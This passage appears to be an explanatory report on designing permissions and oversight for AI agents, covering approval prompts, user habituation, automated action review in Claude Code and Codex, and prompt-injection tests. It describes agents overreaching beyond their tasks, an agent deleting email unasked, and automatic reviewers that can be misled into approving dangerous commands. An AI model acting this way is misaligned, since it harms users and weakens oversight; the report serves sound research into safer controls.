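Both misconceptions are easy to correct in principle. Zheng and colleagues have written a guide to OpenClaw for people without technical training that explains seven kinds of risk in plain language and gives steps to reduce each. They also provide an add-on that configures some of the security settings automatically. They argue that protection doesn't have to be limited to experts. They base this on the guide's clarity and the add-on's convenience, and don't list a test with non-technical users among their contributions.

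The guide warns about malicious add-ons and cites a study in which three security scanners checked 67,453 submissions to OpenClaw's marketplace. More than 80% of the add-ons that at least one scanner flagged passed the other two. A reader who takes this seriously has no simple way to check the guide's own add-on and has to decide whether to trust its makers.

General warnings seem to do little. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which non-programmers frequently missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses of code, even after an explicit warning that the AI makes mistakes. Yue's case shows that people with professional knowledge can make mistakes too. She called hers a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the toy inbox had gone well. One case can't show that education is useless, but she probably didn't lack information about AI.

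Tools that inform people while they work are more likely to reach them at the right moment. PrivWeb, which Zhang and colleagues built after their interviews, highlights personal information on a web page and hides it from the agent unless the user allows access. For the most sensitive kinds, it stops the agent and asks the user. In a test with 14 people, it reduced perceived privacy risk without requiring more mental effort. But its detector was only 75.4% accurate on average. People who feel safer because of the highlights may not notice information the tool missed, so lower perceived risk doesn't prove that they understand the system better.

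Few studies have checked whether people retain what user-facing privacy tools teach them. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) was designed to check this. Ten computer science students used an imitation of ChatGPT, first without and then with a panel that appeared when they tried to send details such as a name or home address. The panel offered to disguise the details, linked to privacy settings and answered common questions. The students answered the same survey questions about privacy at least a week before the sessions and at least a week afterwards.

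This design can detect whether people still remember and can explain an idea after a week, but not whether they will apply it to a new product a year later. Ten computer science students also can't represent ordinary users. People used the panel to learn about what they typed themselves, which is easier to inspect than what an agent reads or sends on its own.

Teaching probably works best for a few ideas that hold across products, such as "a typed rule is a request" and "a new setting may not undo an old permission". Even "a setting is a limit" would need a qualification, because in Claude Cowork's Auto mode the model may itself approve an action marked "Needs approval". Users who understand compaction still need a product that lets them withhold the delete tool.

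A product could also correct the misconception when a user acts on it. If Nora typed "don't delete anything until I say so", the software could display, "This is an instruction, which the assistant may forget. Do you also want to block deletion?" She could then set an enforced limit with one click, without having to know beforehand that it differs from an instruction.

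## Setting rules in advance and approving actions one at a time

Even if Nora can block her assistant from deleting messages with one click, she still has to decide whether to do so. "Never" would stop it from clearing out spam, and "allow" would let it delete anything. "Ask" lets her decide about each message when the assistant is about to delete it, when she will know more but may be busy. She could also leave the decision to automatic review. Two experiments from 2026 compared what happens to unwanted actions under these arrangements. Yan studied people who don't work in software, and Anthropic studied paid testers using its programming agent.

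### One scripted day, three designs

Yan recruited US adults online in August 2026, excluded anyone who worked in the software industry, and paid $10 for a session of about 11 minutes. Of the 121 people who finished, 113 remained after Yan applied exclusion rules registered in advance. They all supervised the same imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 actions, such as booking a ride to the airport. In the other seven, the assistant overreached by calling the airport, adding travel insurance, buying a lounge pass, deleting an old timesheet, reading bank transactions, reading private messages and announcing the trip publicly. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including the amount or recipient, and nothing marked an action as overreach.

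The three groups made their decisions differently:

- 34 people allowed or denied every action themselves.
- 44 people had automatic review. Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action before the study, letting eight through and referring ten to the user, including all seven overreach actions. It couldn't block anything itself.
- 35 people first set a standing rule for each of Yan's four kinds of consequence (spending, sending or publishing, deleting, and accessing private information). Five of the 18 actions fell outside these categories and went ahead automatically.

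| Average per person | Approving every action | Automatic review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, the people with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), letting through about 1.4 more unwanted actions per person. They also blocked 14.5 points less than the automatic-review group, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. All three groups completed nearly all the required actions, so the other two groups didn't do better simply by refusing everything.

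Standing rules cut the number of prompts, but setting them took up most of the time saved. The remaining 13 seconds or so were too uncertain to distinguish from no saving at all. The saving would probably grow over a longer period, since people set the rules only once.

The rules mostly sent decisions back to the people who wrote them. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The 35 people each faced seven overreach actions, 245 in total. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The "ask" rules prompted users about the other 199, and users approved 133 of them. Users therefore explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead.

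### Why people chose "ask"

For three of the four categories, "ask" was a sensible choice:

| Category | Actions the tasks required | Overreach | People who chose "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend money | $35 airport ride | $12 travel insurance, $25 lounge pass | 31 of 35 |
| Send or publish | Dinner RSVP, message to roommate, meeting invitation | Call to the airport, public post | 31 of 35 |
| Delete | Promotional email, duplicate itinerary | Old timesheet | 29 of 35 |
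| Private information | None | Bank transactions, private messages | 23 of 35 |

Each of these contained both required actions and overreach, so only an "ask" rule could handle every action correctly. Many participants also had mixed views about a category before the simulated day began. When Yan asked them beforehand about two examples from each category, they answered the two differently in 66 of the 140 cases, and 53 of those became "ask" rules.

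Private information was different because both actions in that category were overreach. "Never" would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants couldn't know in advance that "never" would be safe for the tasks, and someone who might want help with a budget next month has a reason not to rule out access to bank records. But some also seemed reluctant to commit. In 22 cases across the four categories, a participant had given the same answer, "never" or "allow", to both examples, but chose the matching rule in only half of these cases.

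We can also estimate the effect of this reluctance from Yan's figures. In this group, 36 of the 70 attempts to read private information succeeded. If everyone had chosen "never" for that category and decided everything else as before, the group would have blocked 133 of the 245 overreach actions, or about 54%. That would have closed nearly three-quarters of the gap with people who approved actions one at a time. The rest of the gap comes from what participants did when asked about spending, sending and deleting.

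### Why they approved so much when asked

People with standing rules approved 66.8% of the overreach actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action by hand approved 40.3%, and those with automatic review approved 46.1%. The standing-rules group had the highest approval rate for each of the seven actions. For example, 61.3% of those asked about the lounge pass approved it, compared with 32.4% of those who reviewed every action by hand.

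Part of this difference comes from who received the prompts. People firmly opposed to an action could choose "never", which left the more willing ones to answer. This can't explain the whole difference, because dividing the 133 approvals by all 245 overreach actions, including those the rules had already settled, still gives about 54%. The airport call, which nearly everyone approved, doesn't account for the difference either. Without it, the rates are 60.7% for standing rules and 32.4% for approving every action.

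People who have just written rules may feel protected by them and take a prompt as a sign that the rules are working. Refusing a specific offer may also be harder than refusing in principle. Participants approved 24 of the 56 prompts for things to which they had answered "never" in the questions beforehand. Some may have reconsidered for good reasons once they saw the details. Yan didn't collect participants' reasons, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

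Approving overreach isn't always a mistake. Yan defines overreach as going beyond the task, and many travellers would welcome $12 insurance they hadn't thought to request. The experiment therefore measures how well people kept the assistant to its task, not how well they avoided harm. Participants in all three groups reported a similarly high sense of control, so they probably wouldn't have noticed that one arrangement let more overreach through.

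The study has several weaknesses. It has a single author, and its participants supervised a script with none of their own money or secrets at stake. The three designs differed in several ways at once, so the study cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules. Yan also extended recruitment for the standing-rules group alone, and 19 of its 35 members joined then. In the original, fully randomised sample, the gap between this group and the one that approved every action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, but the standing-rules group had only 16 people. The data supported neither of Yan's registered directional predictions, which concerned time and agreement with earlier preferences. The study had no ethics review because Yan had no access to a review board. Participants did give informed consent, and the lack of review matters more for their protection than for the results.

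The result is still a useful warning about the "ask" option. "Ask" appears between "allow" and "never" in the menu and looks like a cautious compromise, but it doesn't limit the assistant if the user then says yes.

### What a 97% approval rate shows

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, but a programmer using an agent may answer hundreds. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, compared with the 93% it reported in March in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). The company takes the 97% as a sign that many users click through by reflex.

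They may well do so, but the approval rate can't show it. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 5 are dangerous:

| Reviewer | Approval rate | Dangerous requests stopped | Harmless requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 99.5% | 5 | 0 |
| Approves everything | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects the dangerous 5 and 25 others | 97% | 5 | 25 |
| Rejects 30 harmless requests | 97% | 0 | 30 |

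Approval rates don't measure how well reviewers catch dangerous requests. The perfect reviewer approves a larger share of requests than Anthropic's users do, and two reviewers can both approve 97% even if one stops every dangerous request and the other stops none. The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because people may have become less careful or the agent may have made fewer bad requests.

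OpenAI's experience with automatic review supports this point. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the model that reviews Codex's requests to act outside its sandbox. The model approved 99.1% of these requests in a sample of OpenAI's own traffic. Since a model doesn't get tired, the rate is high because most requests are harmless, not because of fatigue.

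In the survey of practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, so the first figure is probably too high. Slipping in a request that a careful reader would refuse is a better way to measure how carefully people read.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

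Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work with Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving the command did nothing, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic review.

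The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, and automatic review stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that automatic review blocked 800 that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that it allowed. The remaining cells of the table follow from these numbers:

| | Automatic review blocked it | Automatic review allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
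| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice different things from the first, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that automatic review missed. Requiring both to approve every command would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The main reasons for caution about the 13.6% are its source and the test conditions. With more than a thousand testers, chance could have shifted the figure by only about two points either way. Like the settings-file figures, it comes from Anthropic's post in favour of automatic review, and the company benefits when customers let its agents work for longer without interruption. The testers had no files of their own to lose and may have assumed that nobody would let them do real damage. A programmer working on their employer's customer database would probably take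 more care, though being watched may have made the testers more careful than they would be at home.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms, because Anthropic doesn't say how many harmless requests each reviewer stopped in this experiment. That number matters because a reviewer who rejected every request would have stopped all the dangerous commands but made the agent useless. Anthropic reported in its March post that automatic review blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions by its own staff, which suggests that automatic review doesn't score well just by blocking everything, although that figure comes from an earlier version reviewing different actions.

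Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepted in a blog post the day after the announcement that automatic review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about its security.

Anthropic also looked at real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automatic review. This avoids the artificial setting, but a model graded the harm, and users may have chosen different modes for different kinds of work. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged 10 in every 1,000 manual sessions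 but 30 in every 1,000 automatic ones, serious harm would be slightly more common under automatic review (0.72 sessions per 1,000, compared with 0.63). Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so the comparison doesn't show which mode is safer overall.

### How people get used to prompts

In the tester experiment, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Automatic review didn't get worse as sessions went on. Some of the drop may reflect differences between people with short and long sessions if Anthropic didn't randomize where it planted the command. But the drop fits what researchers have found about repeated security warnings.

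Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps happening without consequence. When Nora approves a harmless request, her work continues and nothing bad follows. If she stops to read it first, she loses a few seconds and finds nothing wrong. If 5 requests in 1,000 are dangerous, the chance that her first 100 are all harmless is 0.995^100, or about 61%. In that case, she will have clicked "Allow" 100 times without harm before she sees a dangerous request. That request also looks much like the others, so nothing prompts her to slow down.

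*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes two further mechanisms. In automation bias, people trust an automated system so much that they stop keeping track of the task themselves and fail to notice when the system is wrong. In decision fatigue, people scrutinize each decision less as they make more of them, until review becomes a reflex. The distinction matters for design because a break might help a tired reviewer but wouldn't help one who has learned from experience that the prompts don't matter.

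People sometimes have good reason to become more relaxed about a risk. *Digital Security Under Compound Threats* (2026), a study of North Korean defectors in China, separates two kinds of habituation to invisible risks. Some people relaxed because they had learned more about the threat and could protect themselves more precisely, while others relaxed only because time had passed and nothing seemed to have happened. Their circumstances were far more dangerous than Nora's, but the distinction applies to her too. She can reasonably stop checking calendar changes because she has learned that she can undo them, but if she stops checking outgoing email because no one has complained yet, she hasn't learned anything about the risk.

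A third of the programmers surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and linked 80 of them to users who had turned on automatic approval of everything. These users had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

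### What the approval card leaves out

Tiredness can explain only a small part of what the testers missed, because they let through about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Some may not have cared, and others may not have understood what they were approving.

Approval cards for programmers often show a command but not its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 31 of its reports to uninformative prompts and gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command that runs whatever code the file contains. Nora's cards are easier to read, but a card that describes one step can still hide the combined effect of several. Suppose she tells the assistant to send her accountant only the yearly totals. The assistant copies every bank transaction into a file called "report" and then asks to send "report" to the accountant. She knows the recipient and was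 expecting a report, so she has good reason to approve.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether better cards help in cases like this. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the restrictions that a user had set. Twenty people saw each of four versions of the card:

| What the card showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical decision time |
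|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Unlike Anthropic's experiment, this one measured both kinds of error. People with fuller cards approved far fewer unsafe requests and rejected slightly more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from extra information. Stating the combined effect ("the attachment was built from raw invoice rows") seemed to help further, but the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. It made no difference when the violation depended on a connection across several steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either version.

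The researchers describe their analysis as exploratory. Participants also had more reason than usual to pay attention, because half of the requests were unsafe. In ordinary use, nearly all requests would be harmless, and people would get used to approving them, which would make even the best card less effective. Even in this study, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests after reading a card designed to expose the problem.

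Better cards also take longer to read. At the speeds in this study, reviewing 1,000 requests would take about four and a half hours with the short description and more than nine hours with the most informative card. Users are unlikely to spend nine hours looking for five dangerous requests, but Nora might reasonably spend half a minute on such a card if she saw only a few each week.

Some products let users do more than approve or reject an action. Wang and colleagues found agent systems that let people edit an action's details before approving it, or attach comments to a plan. If Nora noticed an extra zero in a payment, she could then correct €1,800 to €180 on the card instead of rejecting the payment and explaining the mistake to the assistant.

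### Where automatic review goes wrong

Automatic review can be as thorough on the thousandth request as on the first. It can also use less text than the agent has. Anthropic gives its reviewing model the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but removes the agent's own explanations and the contents of files and web pages. This prevents a plausible but misleading explanation from influencing the review, and hostile text in a document can't reach the reviewing model directly.

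The review has a fast first stage that leans towards blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders only what the first has flagged. In Anthropic's March tests, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of real overreach that the system missed from 6.6% to 17%.

That 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says that automatic review may be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. In its August announcement, the company still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

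In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automatic reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. If Nora says "sort out my inbox", the reviewer might treat that as consent to delete ten years of messages permanently. She therefore still needs to say what she wants, even with automatic review.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report similar strengths and weaknesses. Their reviewer denied 90.3% of artificial test cases in which the agent went too far, and sessions stopped for human approval about 200 times less often than with manual approval. But they found cases in which the reviewer could be misled into approving commands. They are fixing these, but they don't expect this kind of system ever to provide a guarantee.

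In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, an outside company paid by Anthropic, tested both products against prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models with automatic review on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the review and all permission prompts off, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves. Automatic review made a larger measured difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cutting the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI released a newer version of its reviewer soon after the test.

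All these tests involved programming agents or tools built around them. Anthropic says the data in its August announcement are specific to Claude Code, although it has since extended automatic review to most of its apps. Deleting a database is clearly dangerous in almost any project, but whether Nora's sister may know about her blood test depends on what Nora wants. A reviewer that does well on code may therefore do worse on her email.

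Whether a reviewing model blocks actions or refers them to the user matters as much as its accuracy, because users may approve actions without checking them and blocking sometimes gets in their way. In Yan's experiment, the model referred all seven overreach actions to users, who approved 46.1% of them. Blocking all ten actions it referred would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 required actions: the airport ride, the removal of a promotional email and the deletion of a duplicate itinerary.

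When Claude Code blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user. The program returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. In OpenAI's illustration of its own arrangement, 720 of 10,000 actions leave the sandbox and go to the reviewer. The reviewer denies seven, the agent finds a safer alternative for four of those, and the other three reach the user. People are more likely to read three prompts than 720, but neither the agent nor the reviewer could resolve these three.

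### Wanting to be asked and deciding well

More than a fifth of the respondents in *Let the Agent Do It?* refuse blanket permissions and prefer to be asked each time. The students who used OpenClaw also wanted to be asked each time about email to a professor. This preference is reasonable because a prompt lets Nora see what the assistant is about to do and stop it, which she may value even if she nearly always says yes.

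An approval prompt protects a user only if she reads it, has the facts she needs and is willing to refuse. Yan's participants had short, clear descriptions and few prompts, but those with "ask" rules still approved two-thirds of the overreach they were shown. So a product maker can treat a user's choice of "ask" as evidence that she wants a say, but not that she will catch mistakes.

People can also stop approving each action and still supervise the agent. In a study of Claude Code users, Anthropic found that newcomers are less likely to give the agent full freedom. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch for signs of trouble instead of checking every step. This can work for a programmer who notices the agent going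 in the wrong direction and can restore earlier files. It helps Nora less if the first sign of trouble is a payment that has already left her account.

Yan suggests that before people choose "ask", they see examples of the actions they would have to approve and an estimate of how often they would be asked. Nora might see that "ask" on all outgoing email would have produced 60 prompts last week, and decide that she won't read that many. For reversible actions, Yan proposes a short countdown during which the user could cancel, so the assistant wouldn't have to wait for an answer.

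Yan also suggests that the system could turn repeated answers into a narrower rule. After Nora has approved ten emails to her sister, it could offer to allow email to her sister and keep asking about everyone else. But *Let the Agent Do It?*, which draws on interviews and a survey, warns against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may come from fatigue. If Nora approved the ten emails without reading them, a rule based on them would keep allowing emails she had never considered. The system should show her what the new rule would allow, including messages that mention her health or money, and wait for her to confirm it. She might approve that without reading it too, but she would have one decision to think about instead of another 50.

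## Which settings can reasonably be left to users

Nora is a good judge of whether her assistant may email her sister without asking first. She knows her sister and understands the question, and a clumsy message would do little damage. She would be a poor judge of which network addresses the assistant's sandbox may contact, even if a product put both settings on the same page.

A product maker can reasonably leave a setting to users if it is fair for the product's safety to depend on what an ordinary user chooses. The standard is lower for a setting that is only offered as an option. For example, a maker can offer network rules to the few people who want them, as long as everyone else is safe without using them.

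### Five conditions

It is fair to rely on users for a setting when all five of these conditions hold:

1. The right answer depends on something only the user knows. Otherwise an expert can work it out once for everybody, and will usually do it better.
2. The user can state the answer in their own terms. Otherwise someone has to translate it, and the user can't check the translation.
3. The user can see what the setting does. People correct a setting when they notice that it is wrong, and they can't notice what the product hides.
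4. A mistake does limited or reversible damage, mainly to the user. Nora may take risks with her own money, but a friend whose secret leaks never agreed to the risk.
5. The effort is in proportion to what is at stake. People don't use an assistant in order to configure it, and every question takes attention away from the others.

The remedy depends on which condition fails. If an expert could answer as well as Nora, the maker should choose. If she knows the answer but can't express or check it, the maker should reword the setting or add a way to test it. If a mistake could ruin her or hurt someone else, the maker should limit the damage before asking her anything. If the question takes too long to answer, the maker can set a default so that most people don't have to.

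### Cranor's framework

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* (2008) gives designers a four-step process for security tasks that depend on people. Designers list these tasks, automate what they can, work out how people might fail at the rest, and find ways to support them. When deciding what to automate, they should consider whether users have expertise or information that would let them decide better than a default or an automated process. Early antivirus programs, for example, asked users what to do about every virus. Later ones repaired or isolated infected files automatically, because most users had nothing useful to add.

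Some tasks stay with people because software lacks the context to do them, such as judging whether an attachment is suspicious coming from a particular sender. Cranor provides a checklist of ways people can fail at these tasks. They may not notice a message, may stop reading it, or may understand the danger without knowing what to do. They may forget what they learned, fail to recognise a new situation where it applies, or decide that it isn't worth the trouble. Even someone who does everything right may be unable to tell whether it worked. Cranor cites a study by Maxion and Reeder in which Windows XP users had trouble working out which file permissions were in effect.

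Designers can then repeat the process. They might at first reject an automated check because it makes mistakes, then reconsider it after learning that people make more. Automatic review, for example, misses some dangerous commands, but far fewer than Anthropic's testers did.

Cranor mainly compares how well people and software would perform a task. That works for viruses, where nearly everyone wants the same result. It is less helpful when a good result depends on what the user wants, or when a mistake hurts someone else. Nora may be the only person who knows whether she minds her landlord hearing about her friend's divorce, but her friend would bear most of the harm. The condition about who gets hurt covers this case. Cranor describes the framework as a checklist rather than a precise model of how people think, and says it still needs validation.

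### Eight settings

The table applies the five conditions to an ordinary user. The entries are judgements, and a better design could change several of them.

| Setting | Only the user knows | Own terms | Visible effect | Limited harm, mainly to the user | Fair effort | Who should set it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly spending cap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | User |
| Folders never to be deleted | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | User, with a way to recover other files |
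| Who may receive messages | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | User, within the maker's limits |
| Shell-command lists | Partly | No | No | No | No | Maker or administrator |
| Sandbox networking | Partly | No | No | No | No | Maker or administrator |
| Protection from prompt injection | No | No | No | No | No | Maker |
| Content level for an adult | Yes | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Yes | User, above a fixed minimum |
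| Parental controls for a teenager | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Maker first, then parent |

A spending cap lets people control something technical without understanding it. Zheng and colleagues report that a simple OpenClaw query used millions of tokens and cost several hundred dollars because the model kept fetching an entire file. Nora couldn't have predicted that, but she can say she doesn't want to spend more than €20 a month. Zheng and colleagues recommend prepaying that amount without linking a credit card, so that the service stops when the money runs out.

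The prepaid balance limits only what she pays for the model. If the assistant can also use her bank card, she needs a second limit for card payments. The label on that limit also has to show the period it covers. An assistant with a cap of €50 per payment can still spend €1,000 in a day by making 20 payments, while a monthly cap of €300 limits the total however many payments it makes.

It is less clear whether users should be left to list protected folders. Only Nora knows that "Scans 2009" holds the last photographs of her grandmother, but she might forget to list it. If she has ten irreplaceable folders and a 95% chance of remembering each, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The list therefore shouldn't be her only protection. If the software keeps every deleted file for 30 days, she has time to recover a folder she forgot to list. Zheng and colleagues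 also describe a user who asked OpenClaw to organise and archive old email. The agent classified many messages as expired and deleted them. That user had no reason to list things to protect, because they hadn't mentioned deleting anything.

Message recipients are the hardest case in the table. *Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that asks an assistant for the details of a family reunion. The sender may be a cousin or a stranger, and perhaps only the user can tell. But people find it hard to write down such decisions in advance. *Security Automation Considered Harmful?* (Edwards, Poole and Stoll, 2007) cites the researcher Mark Ackerman's criticism of P3P, a web standard that let people specify beforehand what personal information they would disclose to websites. Ackerman objected that it gave users an almost infinite number of choices and couldn't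 handle the inevitable exceptions.

Nora shouldn't have to write a complete policy for everyone she knows. She could name a few people who may receive routine messages, and the software could ask her about anyone else. The software's maker could add limits that don't depend on her list, such as never sending login codes automatically. If she wants to give her sister a code, she can send it herself.

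Lists of allowed shell commands fail because even programmers write lists that allow far more than they appear to. Ordinary users know whether they want the assistant to install programs. The product's maker can ask them that in plain words, and then has to work out which commands install programs.

Sandbox networking can be split in the same way. Edwards and colleagues describe a firewall that asks whether a music player may contact a numeric address through a numbered port. They propose that the music player ask instead and explain that it is connecting to a shop it hasn't connected to before. Nora can answer the second question better because she knows whether she meant to visit a new shop. She may still not recognise a fraudulent shop, so the software should check what it can before asking her.

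Protection from prompt injection meets none of the conditions. Nora has no private preference to contribute, since nobody wants a stranger's hidden text to control their assistant. Zheng and colleagues cite tests of OpenClaw in which its default protections had an average defence rate of only 17% across 47 attack scenarios. They advise users to be suspicious of anything the agent proposes just after it has read a web page or message, unless they explicitly requested it. This is sensible for occasional browsing, but an email assistant does nearly everything just after reading a message. Nora can reasonably choose which accounts to connect, which limits what an attacker could reach, but the maker has to provide all the other protection.

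An adult can usually choose a chatbot's content level. A crime novelist, for example, knows how much violence she wants to read and can tell within a few replies whether the setting suits her. Labels such as "strict" are too vague, so the product should show sample replies at each level. Someone in a mental health crisis is less able to choose well, because poor judgement may lead them to pick a level that harms them. For that reason, and to protect other people, the maker should keep some minimum safeguards in place at every level.

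### Parental controls

Parental controls let one person choose settings for another. A parent knows their child's maturity and bedtime and can easily set a rule such as "no chatting after ten", but may know much less about how a chatbot could harm a teenager. Developers also have trouble defining those risks, so OpenAI offered them ready-made policies.

Parents also can't easily see whether a content setting works. They could read the conversations, but a teenager may be asking about something too frightening to discuss at home. A control that blocks too much, or reports too much to the parent, could stop that teenager from getting help, and the parent might never learn of the mistake.

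The protection also depends on how many parents use the control. Suppose the control halves a teenager's risk of some harm, and all teenagers start with the same risk. Total harm falls by 10% if one parent in five turns it on, but by 40% if the maker turns it on for every teenager and one parent in five turns it off. The real difference could be larger if the teenagers most at risk have the parents least likely to look for the setting.

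The maker should give teenagers' accounts protective settings that work without a parent's involvement. Parents could then add limits, such as quiet hours, based on what they know about their child. They could also relax some limits for an older teenager, but not the ones against serious harm. These controls don't apply if the teenager opens an adult account or uses a different chatbot, so parents shouldn't assume they cover everything their child does with AI.

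### Defaults, fixed limits and permission for one task

Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents' only alternative to constant permission requests is AI-based checks, which users can't always control. Other designs can also reduce the number of requests.

A good default spares users a question they would have answered the same way. The survey of 203 US adults whose sharing preferences varied widely gives some idea of when this works. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much they disagreed about sharing each kind of data, using the standard deviation of their answers. For yes-or-no answers, this is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the share of people who say yes. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 0.5 when they split evenly.

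The standard deviation of answers about music listening history was 0.125, so about 98% of people gave the same answer and a default would suit nearly all of them. For account credentials it was 0.498, a split of roughly 55 to 45, so any default would be wrong for almost half. When people are this divided, the default should be the answer that does less damage when it is wrong. For credentials, that is withholding them, because a user can quickly correct an assistant that withholds her password but can't undo its disclosure to a stranger.

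Other protections should stay in place even when a user clicks "Allow". With a prepaid card, for example, the assistant can't spend more than the card holds. A maker could also require the user to change a limit in a separate app, or make the change take effect the next day. Such limits still work when the user is tired or when a fraudster has made a request look urgent. They can also prevent the assistant from helping in a real emergency. If Nora misses a flight at 11 p.m. and needs a €400 ticket, an assistant with €300 left can't buy it. She can still buy it herself, because the limit applies only to the assistant.

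Permissions tied to one task don't require users to predict what they will want the agent to do later. In the system described in *AC4A* (2026), a user can write a sentence asking to give the agent access to their calendar for July, then review and edit the resulting permission before it takes effect. The system can also infer permissions from the user's request or from the agent's plan. The request is the safer source, because hostile text may already have influenced the plan.

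For the plumber's bill, Nora's assistant would need access to one invoice and permission to pay one account up to €180. If the bill were €240, the assistant would have to ask her. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly recommends that systems separate an agent's permissions from the user's request, and keep those limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

These permissions should expire when the task ends. Otherwise, if Nora did four tasks a week and each left one permission in place, she would have 208 after a year. AC4A lets users remove permissions at any time, but users have to sort out some overlaps themselves. For example, a permission for October can remain after the user adds a broader one, and someone who later removes the broader one may not realise that the October permission still applies.

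The user's ordinary actions can sometimes supply the permission. Edwards and colleagues call this implicit security, following earlier work by Smetters and Grinter. If Nora selects an invoice and picks her accountant's name, the software can take that as permission to send that file to that person and doesn't need to ask her a separate security question.

### Predicting answers from past choices

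Wu and colleagues go further and propose an assistant that learns a user's preferences and makes permission decisions for them. They showed each participant 20 permission questions in areas such as health, travel and finance. In five of these, the agent also asked for data it didn't need.

Participants often couldn't tell which data a task required. When they wrongly believed that data was necessary, they shared it about 78% of the time, even though every question included a warning that the agent might ask for too much. No participant gave appropriate permissions throughout, and only 18.7% did so for at least 90% of the kinds of data they saw. The researchers defined "appropriate" as sharing exactly what the task needed, so deliberately withholding a required passport number also counted as an error.

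These results suggest separating two questions that users have to judge together when they get a single permission request. The maker can check whether a booking tool needs a passport number for a domestic flight, since that is a matter of fact, but it is up to Nora whether to provide it.

Wu and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini model predict a user's choices from the user's earlier decisions, background information about the user, and suggestions based on the choices of similar people. They tested it on 7,563 decisions by 181 participants, using different questions from those it had learned from. It matched the participant's choice 85.1% of the time.

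Participants had agreed to share in about 69% of these cases, so a system that shared everything would have been right 69% of the time. The false-grant rate is therefore more informative. The predictor would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the user had refused. It could also leave uncertain cases to the user. When it answered only with high confidence, it was right 94.4% of the time, but it answered only 25.9% of the requests. For 1,000 requests, these figures work out roughly as follows:

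| Approach | Wrong decisions | Requests left to the user |
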